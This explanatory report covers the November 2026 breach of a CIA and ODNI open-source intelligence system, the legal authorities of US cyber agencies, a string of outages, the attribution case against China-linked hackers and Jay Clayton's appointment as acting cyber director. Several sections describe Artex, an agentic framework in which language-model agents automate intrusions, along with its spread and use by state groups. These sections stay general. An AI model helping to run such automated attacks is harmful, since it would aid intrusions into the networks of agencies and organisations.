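# US cyber leadership and the government's response to the November 2026 intelligence-agency breach

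## Who protects US government networks, and what had happened by late November 2026

In the November 2026 intelligence-agency breach, unidentified hackers broke into an unclassified computer system that US spy agencies use to analyse open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public or purchasable material such as news, social media, satellite images and data sold by brokers. The breach affected the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The New York Times made the breach public on 24 November in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026).

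Email, air travel and bank payments had failed one after another earlier that month, and the White House was replacing its top cybersecurity official when news of the breach came. No single agency protects the government's networks, so what officials could do about the breach depended a good deal on which of them had authority over the affected system.

### The agencies

The CIA gathers foreign intelligence, much of it from human sources, and writes analysis for the president. The NGA, which is part of the Pentagon, works with maps and with satellite and aerial imagery. ODNI coordinates all the country's spy agencies. Jay Clayton has led it as director of national intelligence (DNI) since August 2026.

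The National Security Agency (NSA) is also a spy agency, and is part of the Pentagon. Its chief mission is signals intelligence, the interception of foreign communications. Its director also oversees the security of the computer systems that the military and the spy agencies depend on, a role that gets less attention but matters more here.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend the networks of civilian federal departments and the country's critical infrastructure, such as power and water. By March 2026, CISA had lost at least a third of its staff, according to Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026). The FBI investigates hacking by criminals and foreign spies, and was itself a reported victim in November.

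The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), in the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government. Congress created the director's post to solve a coordination problem, according to *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026). The powers to issue orders and open investigations lie mostly elsewhere. The Senate must confirm the director. On 19 November, President Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, for the post, and the White House announced the choice the next day in *President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director* (2026). *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported on 22 November that Clayton would be acting director until the Senate confirmed Davies.

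### Who can give orders to whom

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 is the main law on the security of federal computers. Its central provision is section 3553 of title 44 of the US Code, which govinfo's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* reproduces in full. Congress last amended that section in 2021, according to the legislative history in Counsel Stack's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*.

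Congress put the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, in charge of security policy for all agencies. The secretary of homeland security carries out that policy, in practice through CISA. Civilian agencies must follow binding operational directives, while ordinary CISA alerts are only advice. In response to a known or suspected threat, the secretary can also issue an emergency directive telling the head of an agency to take "any lawful action" on the operation of a system. Since 2021 the secretary has also been able to hunt for intruders inside federal systems without the agency's permission.

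These powers do not cover national security systems. They also do not cover a system that an intelligence agency or its contractor operates if unauthorised access to its information, or tampering with that information, would have a "debilitating impact" on the agency's mission. (Congress made a parallel exception for the Pentagon.) For intelligence systems that meet this test, the law requires OMB to delegate its authority to the DNI, who then sets the standards and can demand protection in proportion to the risk. The DNI's legal authority over these systems is an authority to make and oversee security policy. On a plain reading, the delegation adds little for national security systems, because Congress had already withheld most of OMB's authority over them, leaving OMB little to delegate.

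An unclassified system can fall outside CISA's responsibility if it counts as a national security system. A system qualifies if it holds information that must stay classified, but Congress listed several other ways to qualify. One is that the system's function, operation or use "involves intelligence activities", whether or not the information is classified. The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026), used a similarly broad description, referring to systems that "process classified information or support military and intelligence missions". A network on which CIA analysts look for intelligence in public material seems to fit easily. There is an exclusion for routine business software, such as payroll, but it limits only the clause on systems critical to military or intelligence missions, and an analysis tool would hardly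 count as routine business software.

The debilitating-impact test looks harder to meet. An ODNI official told The New York Times that there had been no disruptions to critical capabilities, which is weak evidence that the agencies could manage without the system. But even if the system failed that test, it would not come under CISA if it was a national security system.

This leaves some doubt about whether CISA had authority over the system, because The New York Times did not report how the agencies had classed it and Congress did not exempt the CIA as a whole. As the law is worded, CISA's authority would still cover a CIA system that fell under neither exception. The agencies should know how the system was classed, because Trump has ordered each of them to keep an annually updated inventory of the national security systems it owns or operates.

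That order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which Trump signed on 12 June and which contains the current rules for national security systems. The memorandum's definition of these systems includes those that meet the debilitating-impact test, so its rules now cover systems under either exception.

For national security systems, the NSA's director has the role that CISA plays on the civilian side. As National Manager, the director can issue an emergency directive to the head of any agency that owns a threatened system. For the spy agencies' systems, the National Manager sets security requirements in consultation with the DNI, according to a statutory note that Counsel Stack reproduces. The Committee on National Security Systems can also issue binding directives. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it, and its members are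 the secretary of war, the DNI, the OMB director and the NSA director, each acting through a deputy or a chief information officer. The national cyber director and the director of CISA are not members, but they and the director of the CIA may recommend advisers to the committee.

Clayton was already DNI and Trump's AI czar when he gained a third title in November. If the breached system was a national security system, his part in any binding order about it came from his job as DNI rather than from the new title.

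The rules on reporting such incidents were also changing. Trump gave the NSA's director 60 days to recommend new reporting standards, the committee 60 more to adopt them, and the agencies another 60 to rewrite their own procedures. If each step took the full 60 days, the work would finish around 9 December, two weeks after the breach became public. Separately, OMB must require an agency to notify several congressional committees of a data breach within 30 days of discovering it, but a spy agency has to notify only the "appropriate committees".

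### Who leads after a serious attack

Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), the *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, is the basic document for conducting an investigation, which is separate from the power to give orders. Barack Obama issued it in July 2016. Its leadership arrangements apply to a "significant cyber incident", one likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety.

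After such an incident, the FBI leads what the directive calls threat response. It collects evidence at the victim's site, looks for other victims, disrupts the attackers where possible, and works out who they are, which is called attribution. The Department of Homeland Security, today through CISA, leads the technical help, which means fixing the security flaws, limiting the damage, and warning others who may have the same flaws. ODNI leads intelligence support, chiefly by pulling together what the spy agencies know about the threat. A federal agency that was attacked remains responsible for its own operations and staff, and for answering the press and Congress.

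For a large incident, these agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Senior committees of the National Security Council can call for one, as can any two agencies that regularly take part in cyber response. The group coordinates the response but does not change anyone's legal powers.

The scheme fits the November breach a little awkwardly. ODNI was among the victims of the attack, and under the directive it would also lead the intelligence work on it. CISA would lead the technical help, though it probably could not issue orders about the affected system. Trump's June memorandum also gives a role to the NSA's director, who recommends how to respond to incidents affecting national security systems across the government. The New York Times reported that investigators were looking into the breach but did not name their agency.

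PPD-41, a presidential directive from 2016, appears to be still in force. Presidential directives survive a change of administration unless a later one supersedes them, according to *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), a guide by the privacy group EPIC, and EPIC listed PPD-41 without noting a repeal. Trump left PPD-41 out when he ordered a review of several older policies on emergency response, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO aims to streamline critical infrastructure resilience*. In his June memorandum, he rescinded two earlier directives by name, but not PPD-41.

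There is some reason to doubt that PPD-41 is still in force. Before the administration published its cyber strategy in March 2026, DiMolfetta's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that officials planned to re-examine the directive, including its choice of lead agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* noted that the strategy came out without the action plan that was supposed to accompany it. A president can also replace a directive in secret, and EPIC counted one unpublished memorandum among the first eight of Trump's second term. But an unfinished review does not repeal the directive, and no replacement has come to light.

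### The outages of 11 to 17 November

Before anyone outside the government knew of the breach, the public had other computer failures to worry about. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) compiled them for the Associated Press in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

The first outage began on 11 November, when Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and AI assistant Copilot failed around the world for about a day. Microsoft traced the failure to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. On 13 November a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded aircraft across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. Officials attributed the fault to router maintenance. On 16 November a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed customers' payments, and United Airlines held departing flights because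 of its own outage. Apple and Marriott had problems the next day, Apple's caused by an internal update.

The NSA's internal classified network, NSANet, also began to falter on 17 November, though it never went down completely. Tens of thousands of employees sign in to it each morning, and Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* that managers staggered arrivals at the agency's Maryland headquarters to spread the load. By the evening they had closed the campus to most staff. One person told Matishak that the network had been unstable for weeks. Backup centres elsewhere in the country were meant to keep collecting intelligence, and on 20 November an NSA spokesperson said that the agency was operating normally.

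The administration said there was "zero" indication that the failures were linked or that hackers had caused them. Clayton told the House Homeland Security Committee on 18 November that they appeared to come from unrelated technical problems and system upgrades. Four days later, he told Americans on CNN to expect more "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service" as agencies and businesses modernised.

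Clayton did offer a partial explanation that involved AI. In October, after AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, organisations everywhere hurried to install the fixes before attackers could exploit the flaws. Software patched in a hurry sometimes fails to restart, and Clayton said this had happened at the NSA. On 17 November, during the outages, CISA urged organisations to install a fix for another widely used language, Java, in which a start-up called Calif had found a flaw with the help of AI.

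The patching explanation is plausible, but officials applied it to only one of the November outages, the NSA's. Microsoft said that its own failure did not stem from AI or AI agents, and the defect dated from the summer. Officials did not tie the routers or JPMorgan's bug to AI. The explanation does not fit even the NSA's outage perfectly, because the agency spoke of "scheduled routine maintenance", which does not sound rushed. The broader claim that the outages were unconnected relies mainly on statements from the organisations that suffered them. They know their own systems best, but they would also much rather report a bug than a break-in. Still, several of them named a specific and different cause, as one would expect if the faults were unrelated.

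Reports about the NSA conflict. The trade site CyberScoop has listed an intrusion at the agency among the recent incidents, while The New York Times reported officials as saying that a cyberattack did not cause the NSANet outage. The evidence on the outage supports the officials' account. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say*, found no immediate sign of an attack on the first day and pointed to a series of software upgrades. On the second day, a source familiar with the situation told Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, that Clayton's account of PHP maintenance was correct. The explanation had not changed by the fourth day, when Matishak (2026) described the recovery in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*. All of this comes from officials or unnamed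 insiders, so it is not proof, and it concerns only the outage. Hackers can enter a network without disrupting it, so a separate intrusion at the NSA would be consistent with these reports. The outage was very probably a maintenance failure, and an intrusion at the NSA remains unconfirmed.

At the CIA, by contrast, someone had broken in. The Associated Press confirmed the breach through its own source on the day the news came out. The next evening, the White House announced a "coordinated, whole-of-government effort to modernize federal systems" in *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Clayton had been talking about modernising old systems since the outages, so the announcement may not have been a response to the breach, despite its timing.

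### Timeline

- **11 November:** Microsoft 365 services fail worldwide.
- **13 November:** A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration halts flights nationwide.
- **16 November:** A software bug delays payments at JPMorgan Chase.
- **17 November:** The NSA's classified internal network falters.
- **17 November:** CISA issues its alert on Java.
- **18 November:** Clayton appears before the House Homeland Security Committee.
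- **19 November:** Trump picks Davies to replace Sean Cairncross as national cyber director.
- **20 November:** The NSA says that it is back to normal conditions.
- **21 November:** Trump appears to confirm that hackers got into an FBI crime database.
- **22 November:** News breaks that Clayton will be acting national cyber director.
- **24 November:** The New York Times reports the breach of the open-source intelligence system.
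- **25 November:** The White House announces its effort to modernise federal systems.

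## The breach of the CIA and ODNI open-source intelligence system

The officials who described the breach on 24 November all spoke anonymously. Most of what they disclosed was leaked, and the people who spoke to The New York Times wanted anonymity because the matter was sensitive and not yet public. Two remarks were closer to official statements because reporters could attribute one to "a CIA official" and the other to an official with ODNI.

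The agencies disclosed nothing on the record. The CIA declined to comment to The New York Times, CNN and CyberScoop, and the NGA did not respond. Backus and Miller reported in *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech* (2026) that FBI officials referred Newsweek's questions to the CIA, which did not immediately answer them.

### What the hackers reached

Backus and Miller, citing The New York Times, named the CIA and ODNI as users of the system. The newspaper's fuller story also listed the NGA, citing two people.

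Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026), a roundup from a site that uses AI tools to write its stories, seems to contradict that addition. It says two Pentagon officials told Fox News that hackers had not breached the Department of War, which includes the NGA. Both reports could be right if the CIA or ODNI ran the system and NGA analysts only had accounts on it, since hackers could then have exposed the NGA's information without entering any Pentagon network. No official has disclosed who ran the system.

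No one has disclosed what the hackers saw. The Associated Press, relying on one anonymous source, could not establish what information the breach had compromised (Cooper, 2026, *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says*), and neither could The New York Times. The accounts agree that no classified material was involved.

Four sources also described the problem as over: Cooper's source, one of the people who spoke to The New York Times, the CIA official, and one of two people who spoke to Nextgov for DiMolfetta's *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (2026). They may not be four different people, because officials often give several newsrooms the same line. CNN, however, reported that day that it did not yet know whether the agencies had resolved the problem. DiMolfetta's account and the CIA official's both describe the breach as a disruption that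 was over and had not touched classified systems.

"Resolved" is also vague. It could mean the agencies had shut the hackers out and fixed the vulnerability, or only that the system was running again. Either way, the agencies would not get back any data the hackers had copied.

### "Disruption" and "critical capabilities"

The CIA official told the Washington Examiner that there had been "a disruption to an unclassified network". The ODNI official said there had been "no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems". The two statements are compatible, because the ODNI official did not rule out disruption to a network that was neither critical nor classified.

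Both officials were answering a question about outages, but the more important question about a breach is whether outsiders read or copied anything. Hackers can copy files without disrupting a system, and an outage doesn't necessarily involve any loss of data. The NSA's network apparently failed for days the week before without losing any records. After two weeks of failures at airlines, banks and Microsoft, the word "disruption" made the break-in sound like another one. It is impossible to tell whether the officials intended that, and the word may have been accurate if the agencies took the system offline to deal with the hackers.

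A source who spoke to CyberScoop was more forthcoming, calling the incident a hack, acknowledging a disruption and describing the exposure as limited, according to Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*. The source also referred to "our classified networks", which suggests someone inside one of the affected agencies. The source added that no other systems were "currently at risk", which leaves open whether others had been at risk a few days earlier.

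### Why unclassified data can matter

Ben Bernstein, who manages cybersecurity advisers at the security company Huntress, told Starks that the breach matters even if everything in the system was public or for sale. He granted that the raw material is no state secret, but argued that an adversary would gain more from seeing what the CIA and ODNI do with it. He said analysts' searches and the topics they track would give "a solid look at U.S. intelligence priorities and blind spots" without the intruder having to open a classified file.

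Anyone can buy satellite pictures of a port or a company's shipping records, but the list of analysts' searches is not for sale. If analysts spent a week looking up one port and one company, whoever uses the port would learn from that list that the CIA was interested, perhaps early enough to move the cargo.

Bernstein's point that the searches could reveal the agencies' blind spots is weaker than his point that they could reveal the agencies' priorities. If analysts never searched for a subject, they may have been ignoring it or studying it on a classified network, and an intruder who saw only the unclassified searches could not tell which.

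The agencies also buy data from vendors, which The New York Times noted can be highly revealing, especially when combined with other data. A file of mobile phone locations, for example, may contain no names, but an analyst can match it with property records. A phone that spends every night at one address probably belongs to someone who lives there, and if it spends every working day at a military laboratory, its owner probably works there. A foreign government could buy many of the same files, so it would gain most from stealing them if the agencies had already matched them with other records. Officials have not disclosed whether this system held phone locations or similar data.

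The source's assurance that exposure was limited does not settle these worries, because the source did not explain what "limited" meant. A search history is small, so the hackers could have taken it even if they took few files. But if they never reached analysts' accounts or saved searches, most of Bernstein's concern would not apply.

Bernstein, who commented by email from outside the government, described what an intruder could learn from such a system. He did not claim to know what these intruders had learned. Officials know more about that, but they have an interest in making the loss sound small.

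A comment by Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive hacking company Twenty, slightly favours the officials. He told Nextgov that hackers who use AI tools gain speed but lose stealth and depth, as Constantin reported in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026). If that held here, the hackers may have taken what was easiest to reach and left, but Lin was talking about such tools in general. Ten days after its first story, The New York Times still found it unclear how significant the breach was. Bernstein's argument shows that the loss could be serious even if every stolen document was public, and officials have disclosed nothing that settles whether it was serious.

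Bernstein also thought that such systems are hard to secure because they have to stay open to the public internet. This is partly true, since a system that collects web pages has to connect to the internet and may fetch malicious pages. But it does not have to accept logins from the whole internet, so the need to collect web pages does not by itself explain how someone got in.

### Where Artex came from

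Some of the people who spoke to The New York Times believed that the hackers had used Artex. CISA calls Artex an agentic offensive framework, meaning software in which AI agents, driven by a language model, automate stages of a cyberattack. Its origin is part of the case against China.

An engineer who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27 published Artex on the code-sharing site GitHub. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. Greig dates the release to August 2026, while The New York Times dates it to July. Artex was meant to help organisations attack their own systems and find the weak points before someone else does, but a tool that is good at this is equally good at breaking into other people's systems.

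The developer removed the code on 8 October, after hackers had begun using it. *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'* (Cox, 2026) quoted the accompanying statement, in which the developer denied any link to the attacks and called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent". Other people already had copies by then, and an English translation appeared on GitHub the same day.

Researchers have since measured Artex's spread by counting the consoles visible on the public internet. Operators use these web pages to control the tool. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that they found 8,427 consoles between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer removed the code. New consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

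These figures overstate the number of hackers. The researchers counted internet addresses, so they counted a console twice if it moved to another server, and many consoles belong to researchers or to professionals hired to test companies' defences. The removal may not have caused the surge, since news of the attacks was spreading at the same time. But the trend is too steep for these problems to explain. By late November a great many people had Artex, and most had got it within the previous seven weeks.

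The FBI warned in an alert on 13 November that both cybercriminals and nation-states were using Artex. Cox also found signs of hackers who were after money.

Chinese state hackers were also early users of Artex. In October the security company CrowdStrike linked the tool to a China-backed group that it calls Vapor Panda. The group had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries and broken into 140 of them in 11 days, according to *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026). A week earlier, *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) had described a campaign against hundreds of organisations by a China-linked state group called Storm-0940. Microsoft has also named Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for hacking American telephone companies, as a user. Security companies invent their own names for hackers, so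 some of these groups may overlap.

### What the use of Artex reveals about the attacker

As of 24 November, investigators did not know who was responsible. Two people told The New York Times that some early signs, including the use of Artex, suggested China was responsible.

What counts is how much more often China-linked hackers use Artex than other hackers who might have attacked the same system. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio:

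ratio = (share of China-linked attacks that use Artex) ÷ (share of other attacks that use Artex)

An investigator can update the odds that China-linked hackers carried out the breach by multiplying them by this ratio. For example, if China-linked hackers use Artex in 30% of their attacks and everyone else uses it in 15%, the ratio is 2. Even odds of 1:1 would then become 2:1, raising the probability from 50% to 67%.

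Nobody has published the real shares, so the numbers in this table are illustrative. The last two columns give the chance that China-linked hackers were responsible, given that the attacker used Artex.

| China-linked attacks using Artex | Other attacks using Artex | Ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 30% | 15% | 2 | 67% | 89% |
| 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% | 98% |

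Finding Artex is strong evidence of Chinese involvement if other hackers hardly ever use it, but no evidence if they use it as often as Chinese groups do. An investigator therefore needs to know how common Artex is among other hackers, as well as that Chinese groups use it.

The ratio has probably fallen since the summer. In August very few people had Artex and its interface was in Chinese, so its use in an attack greatly reduced the number of possible attackers. By the time of the breach there was a popular English version. Artex also required little skill. "Even my grandmother can use it", a security researcher told ABC News for *What is ARTEX* (2026).

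The console count is not a sound basis for the ratio. The Hacker News reported that 80% of the consoles with a readable title had a Chinese interface and 19% an English one. This does not mean that an Artex user is about four times as likely to be Chinese as not, because the figures show which version people installed, and an operator may not speak that version's language. Many Chinese speakers who use Artex also have no connection with the Chinese government. Most importantly, the ratio should compare people who would try to break into an American spy agency's system, and they are hardly a random sample of people who download security software.

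Chinese state groups probably make up a larger share of the known Artex attacks than of all Artex attacks. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have good commercial reasons to publish reports on campaigns by foreign states, and less reason to report on smaller crimes, such as a teenager hacking a dental practice.

There is also some doubt about whether the tool was Artex. According to ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026), neither the CIA nor ODNI had confirmed this by 25 November. Artex runs on the attacker's own server, so investigators do not find a copy on the victim's computers and have to recognise it by the traces of its behaviour. Amazon executives said in DiMolfetta's *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (2026) that tools of this kind do leave such traces. But the traces do not identify the person using the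 tool, and Artex would be a very convenient choice for someone who wanted to frame China. ABC News observed that people have also begun to use the name "Artex" for the whole class of AI hacking tools. If an official used the name in that loose sense, it would reveal even less about who was responsible, since other tools in the class have other makers.

Artex should therefore raise suspicion of China somewhat, but it should not take an investigator from real doubt to near certainty.

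### The case against China-linked hackers

By early December officials had become more confident. Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026) quoted a 4 December New York Times report that hackers tied to China were "most likely responsible" for several recent intrusions. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) said officials were quite confident that such hackers had broken into the open-source intelligence system in particular. The CIA again declined to comment.

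Political Wire's headline dropped the story's "most likely" and named China itself instead of hackers tied to China. China's intelligence services work alongside a vast network of contractors, according to Western officials, and a contractor might break into a system without orders and look for a buyer afterwards. Beijing routinely denies such accusations. When the story appeared, the US government had not published a formal attribution, and the officials' judgement did not identify a particular group.

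The reasons for the officials' growing confidence are only partly public. They became more confident after investigating the breaches, according to the New York Post's summary of the story, which Inquisitr relayed. The Post considered Artex's presence in all three attacks a major sign of Chinese involvement. The attacks hit the spy agencies' system, an FBI crime database and the Agriculture Department.

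Finding the same tool in three attacks is only slightly stronger evidence of who was responsible than finding it in one. If one group carried out all three attacks, it chose its tool once and used it three times. An investigator who doubled the odds for each attack would multiply them by 8, when the evidence justified multiplying them by about 2. If different groups carried out the attacks, the tool's use at the Agriculture Department doesn't help identify who broke into the CIA's system. Officials seem to have changed their minds about whether the attacks were connected. In November some of CNN's sources saw no apparent connection between the CIA and FBI breaches, and Fox News described any link as unclear.

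Evidence from the hackers' own equipment could be much more useful, because it is much harder for hackers to share than a program anyone can download. Constantin reported that SpyCloud, a security company in Texas, gave The New York Times research from a server that the hackers appeared to have rented. Such a server may contain stolen files, lists of other targets or a careless login from a personal account, and it may show when the operators work.

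China was a plausible suspect before anyone identified the tool. Chinese intelligence services have targeted American agencies for years, and analysts' searches are more useful to a foreign government than to a thief. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told The New York Times that China's hackers are often among the first to use a better tool.

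However, the choice of target is weaker evidence than it would have been a few years ago. An attacker once had to single out a CIA system and work to break into it. Artex typically tries known flaws against its targets, and the FBI warned that people with minimal expertise could use it to attack several organisations at once. Such a person could get into an intelligence agency's system more or less by accident.

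Still, a hacker with ties to China seems a more likely culprit than a low-skilled criminal. The history and the value of the data both support that conclusion, and the officials who could see the unpublished evidence became more confident of it over ten days of investigation. Their judgement is the strongest part of the case, but outsiders can check only the use of Artex, which deserves less weight.

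### The investigation

Officials have not said which agency is leading the investigation. Under PPD-41, the FBI would normally lead if the breach counted as significant. The FBI could still be leading even though it referred Newsweek to the CIA, because a victim agency handles its own press.

The date of the breach is uncertain. The New York Times reported only that the agencies had discovered it recently. Multiple sources told Fox News that the CIA, ODNI and FBI were all breached on the same day in the week beginning 16 November. The Independent reported that the CIA breach happened shortly after the FBI breach, while CNN reported on 24 November that the timing was still unknown.

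If Fox News had the date right, the hackers had little more than a week inside the system before the story broke, and perhaps much less. That would only weakly support the claim of limited exposure, because the FBI found that hackers in some Artex attacks went from first choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Fox's sources may also have been giving the day the agencies noticed the hackers, who could have arrived long before.

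On 22 November, Clayton told television interviewers that incidents like the one at the FBI were common and no cause for alarm. According to Fox, hackers had by then broken into a system that his own office used. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told him about the breach.

ThreatRoundup noted on 25 November that nobody had published how the hackers got in, the flaw they used or any technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own records. Artex's habits suggest that it used a known flaw the agencies had not yet patched. But its operators also try passwords in bulk, so they may have guessed a weak password instead.

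To determine how much harm the breach did, the agencies would need a damage assessment, which would estimate what an adversary could have learned. It would have to cover the searches and data sets that the hackers could open, including any they did not copy. An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, could separately examine whether managers had neglected the system's security. Cooper, Starks and the New York Times' first story mention neither kind of review, but spy agencies do not usually announce them, so one or both could be under way.

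## How Jay Clayton became acting national cyber director

Clayton took charge of the Office of the National Cyber Director two days before the breach became public. The office changed leaders twice in four days, in a reshuffle that began while the country was still recovering from the outages and ended with his appointment.

### Why Cairncross left

Sean Cairncross, the outgoing director, had been an executive at the Republican National Committee and, in Trump's first term, ran the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a foreign aid agency. He had worked with the intelligence agencies, but Otto (2026), in *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director*, noted that he lacked a technical or cyber background. He appeared on stage at a technology conference in California on 16 November, and by 19 November he was leaving the post.

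Reporters heard two versions of why Cairncross left. *Scoop* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) broke the news on 19 November and described the parting as amicable. Two sources told its reporters that Cairncross did not want to serve another two years and was leaving now so that the Senate could confirm a successor before Democrats took control of it in January. *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (Hanson, 2026) relayed a harsher account that two White House officials gave Axios. They said that Stephen Miller, Trump's new chief of staff, had pushed Cairncross out, and one added that Cairncross "lacked the strong cyber credentials to perform the job". *Kirsten Davies replaces Cairncross as US national cyber director* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a source who said that Trump "fully supported" firing him.

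Both versions may be true, since Cairncross may already have been reluctant to stay when Miller told him it was time to go. Each side also had a reason to prefer its own version, because Cairncross's friends would rather he had left by choice, and White House officials who had just been through a week of outages would rather have removed an unqualified director than had him resign.

A lack of credentials cannot have been the whole reason, since Cairncross had no more when Trump picked him in February 2025. By November 2026, Trump had a new chief of staff and his party had lost both houses of Congress. Even staunch allies were accusing the administration of lying about the outages, according to the Associated Press story *White House taps Kirsten Davies as cyber chief after outages rattle Americans* (ABC News, 2026).

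### Davies's three days as acting director

Cabinet members announced Kirsten Davies as the replacement on social media that evening. She had the cybersecurity background that Cairncross lacked. She was chief information security officer at Estée Lauder from 2018 to 2021 and at Unilever from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *White House Nominates Kirsten Davies for Pentagon CIO*. Before that, she held security jobs at Barclays Africa, Hewlett Packard and Siemens. As the Pentagon's chief information officer, she oversaw the military's information technology and cybersecurity strategy, including efforts to replace ageing systems.

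Trump at first made Davies acting director. On the evening of 22 November, Isenstadt and Curi reported that he would instead nominate her for the permanent job, and that Clayton would serve as acting director until the Senate confirmed her. Davies would meanwhile assist Clayton as a senior adviser.

A White House official told Matishak (2026), in *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar*, that Davies had received so much support from industry and government leaders that Trump decided to fill the post permanently. She may well have had that support, but it probably had little effect on the decision. Axios had already reported on 19 November that she was the administration's choice, and its sources had linked Cairncross's exit to the Senate calendar. If the White House wanted a confirmed director before January, it had to nominate someone quickly, regardless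 of how much support she had.

### Whether the breach played a part

Isenstadt and Curi reported Clayton's appointment at 7:31 p.m. Washington time on Sunday, 22 November. Starks confirmed the breach in CyberScoop at about 5 p.m. on Tuesday. News of the appointment therefore came a little under two days before public disclosure of the breach. Stanciuc (2026) put both events in one headline, *US spy agencies hacked as Jay Clayton becomes acting cyber director*, and a hurried reader could think one caused the other.

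The agencies knew about the breach before newspapers reported it. If Fox News had the date right, hackers got into the system in the same week that Trump replaced Cairncross, so the White House could have known about the breach when it chose Clayton. Establishing a link would require evidence that Trump or his staff knew about it before 22 November and changed their plans because of it, and no such evidence has come to light.

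The reshuffle also makes sense without the breach. The outages, Miller's complaint and the Senate calendar are enough to explain why Cairncross left, and the decision to nominate Davies explains why someone else had to stand in. Giving the head of ODNI more responsibility for cybersecurity would also be a little strange as a response to a break-in at ODNI, though a president who wanted one person to deal with the problem might do it.

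### Clayton's other posts

Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates Wall Street, in Trump's first term. He became director of national intelligence in August 2026. From June until then, Trump had filled that post with a temporary appointee from another agency, Bill Pulte, who runs the federal housing finance regulator (Starks, 2026, *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*).

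By early October Trump had also named Clayton AI czar, an informal title for the official who coordinates the government's approach to AI. Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, the administration's senior-level commission on AI. ("SI" is the administration's term for AI.)

The White House counts the SI Force as part of its work on cybersecurity. One official told Starks that chairing it gave Clayton cybersecurity experience, and another told Isenstadt and Curi that the AI job had already brought him into close contact with ONCD, the National Security Council and the NSA. That experience is relevant, but Clayton had only about seven weeks of it. If the White House removed Cairncross because he lacked strong cyber credentials, Clayton was an odd replacement. That objection is weaker because he is only the acting director and has Davies as his adviser.

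### What the acting director can do

Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) in the annual defence act that became law in January 2021. The director is the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and strategy, checks whether agencies' budget proposals fit that strategy, and coordinates the government's plans for responding to serious cyberattacks. The act does not change agency heads' operational authority or give the director power to direct criminal investigations, national security investigations or intelligence activities.

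In responding to the breach, Clayton can use his new post to bring the agencies together, find out what each is doing and take disagreements to the president. The post does not let him order the CIA to disconnect a computer or tell the FBI whom to investigate.

ONCD under Cairncross worked mostly by persuading others and drafting policy. It oversaw the seven-page cyber strategy of March 2026 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). Cairncross helped shape a June executive order that asked AI companies to submit new models for voluntary government testing. Over the summer, he held technical meetings with the leaders of the AI company Anthropic after export controls forced its models offline. The office also offered cybersecurity help to water utilities in Texas and began a six-month pilot for rural hospitals in South Carolina.

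This work required staff, though not the power to give orders, and the office has been losing staff. According to *U.S. cyber leadership vacuum meets the AI era* (Sabin, 2026), several news reports say the office has shrunk during Trump's second term. Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, left in June and joined OpenAI in October. Otto reported that other senior staff left after the June order, including an adviser who had worked on early policy negotiations.

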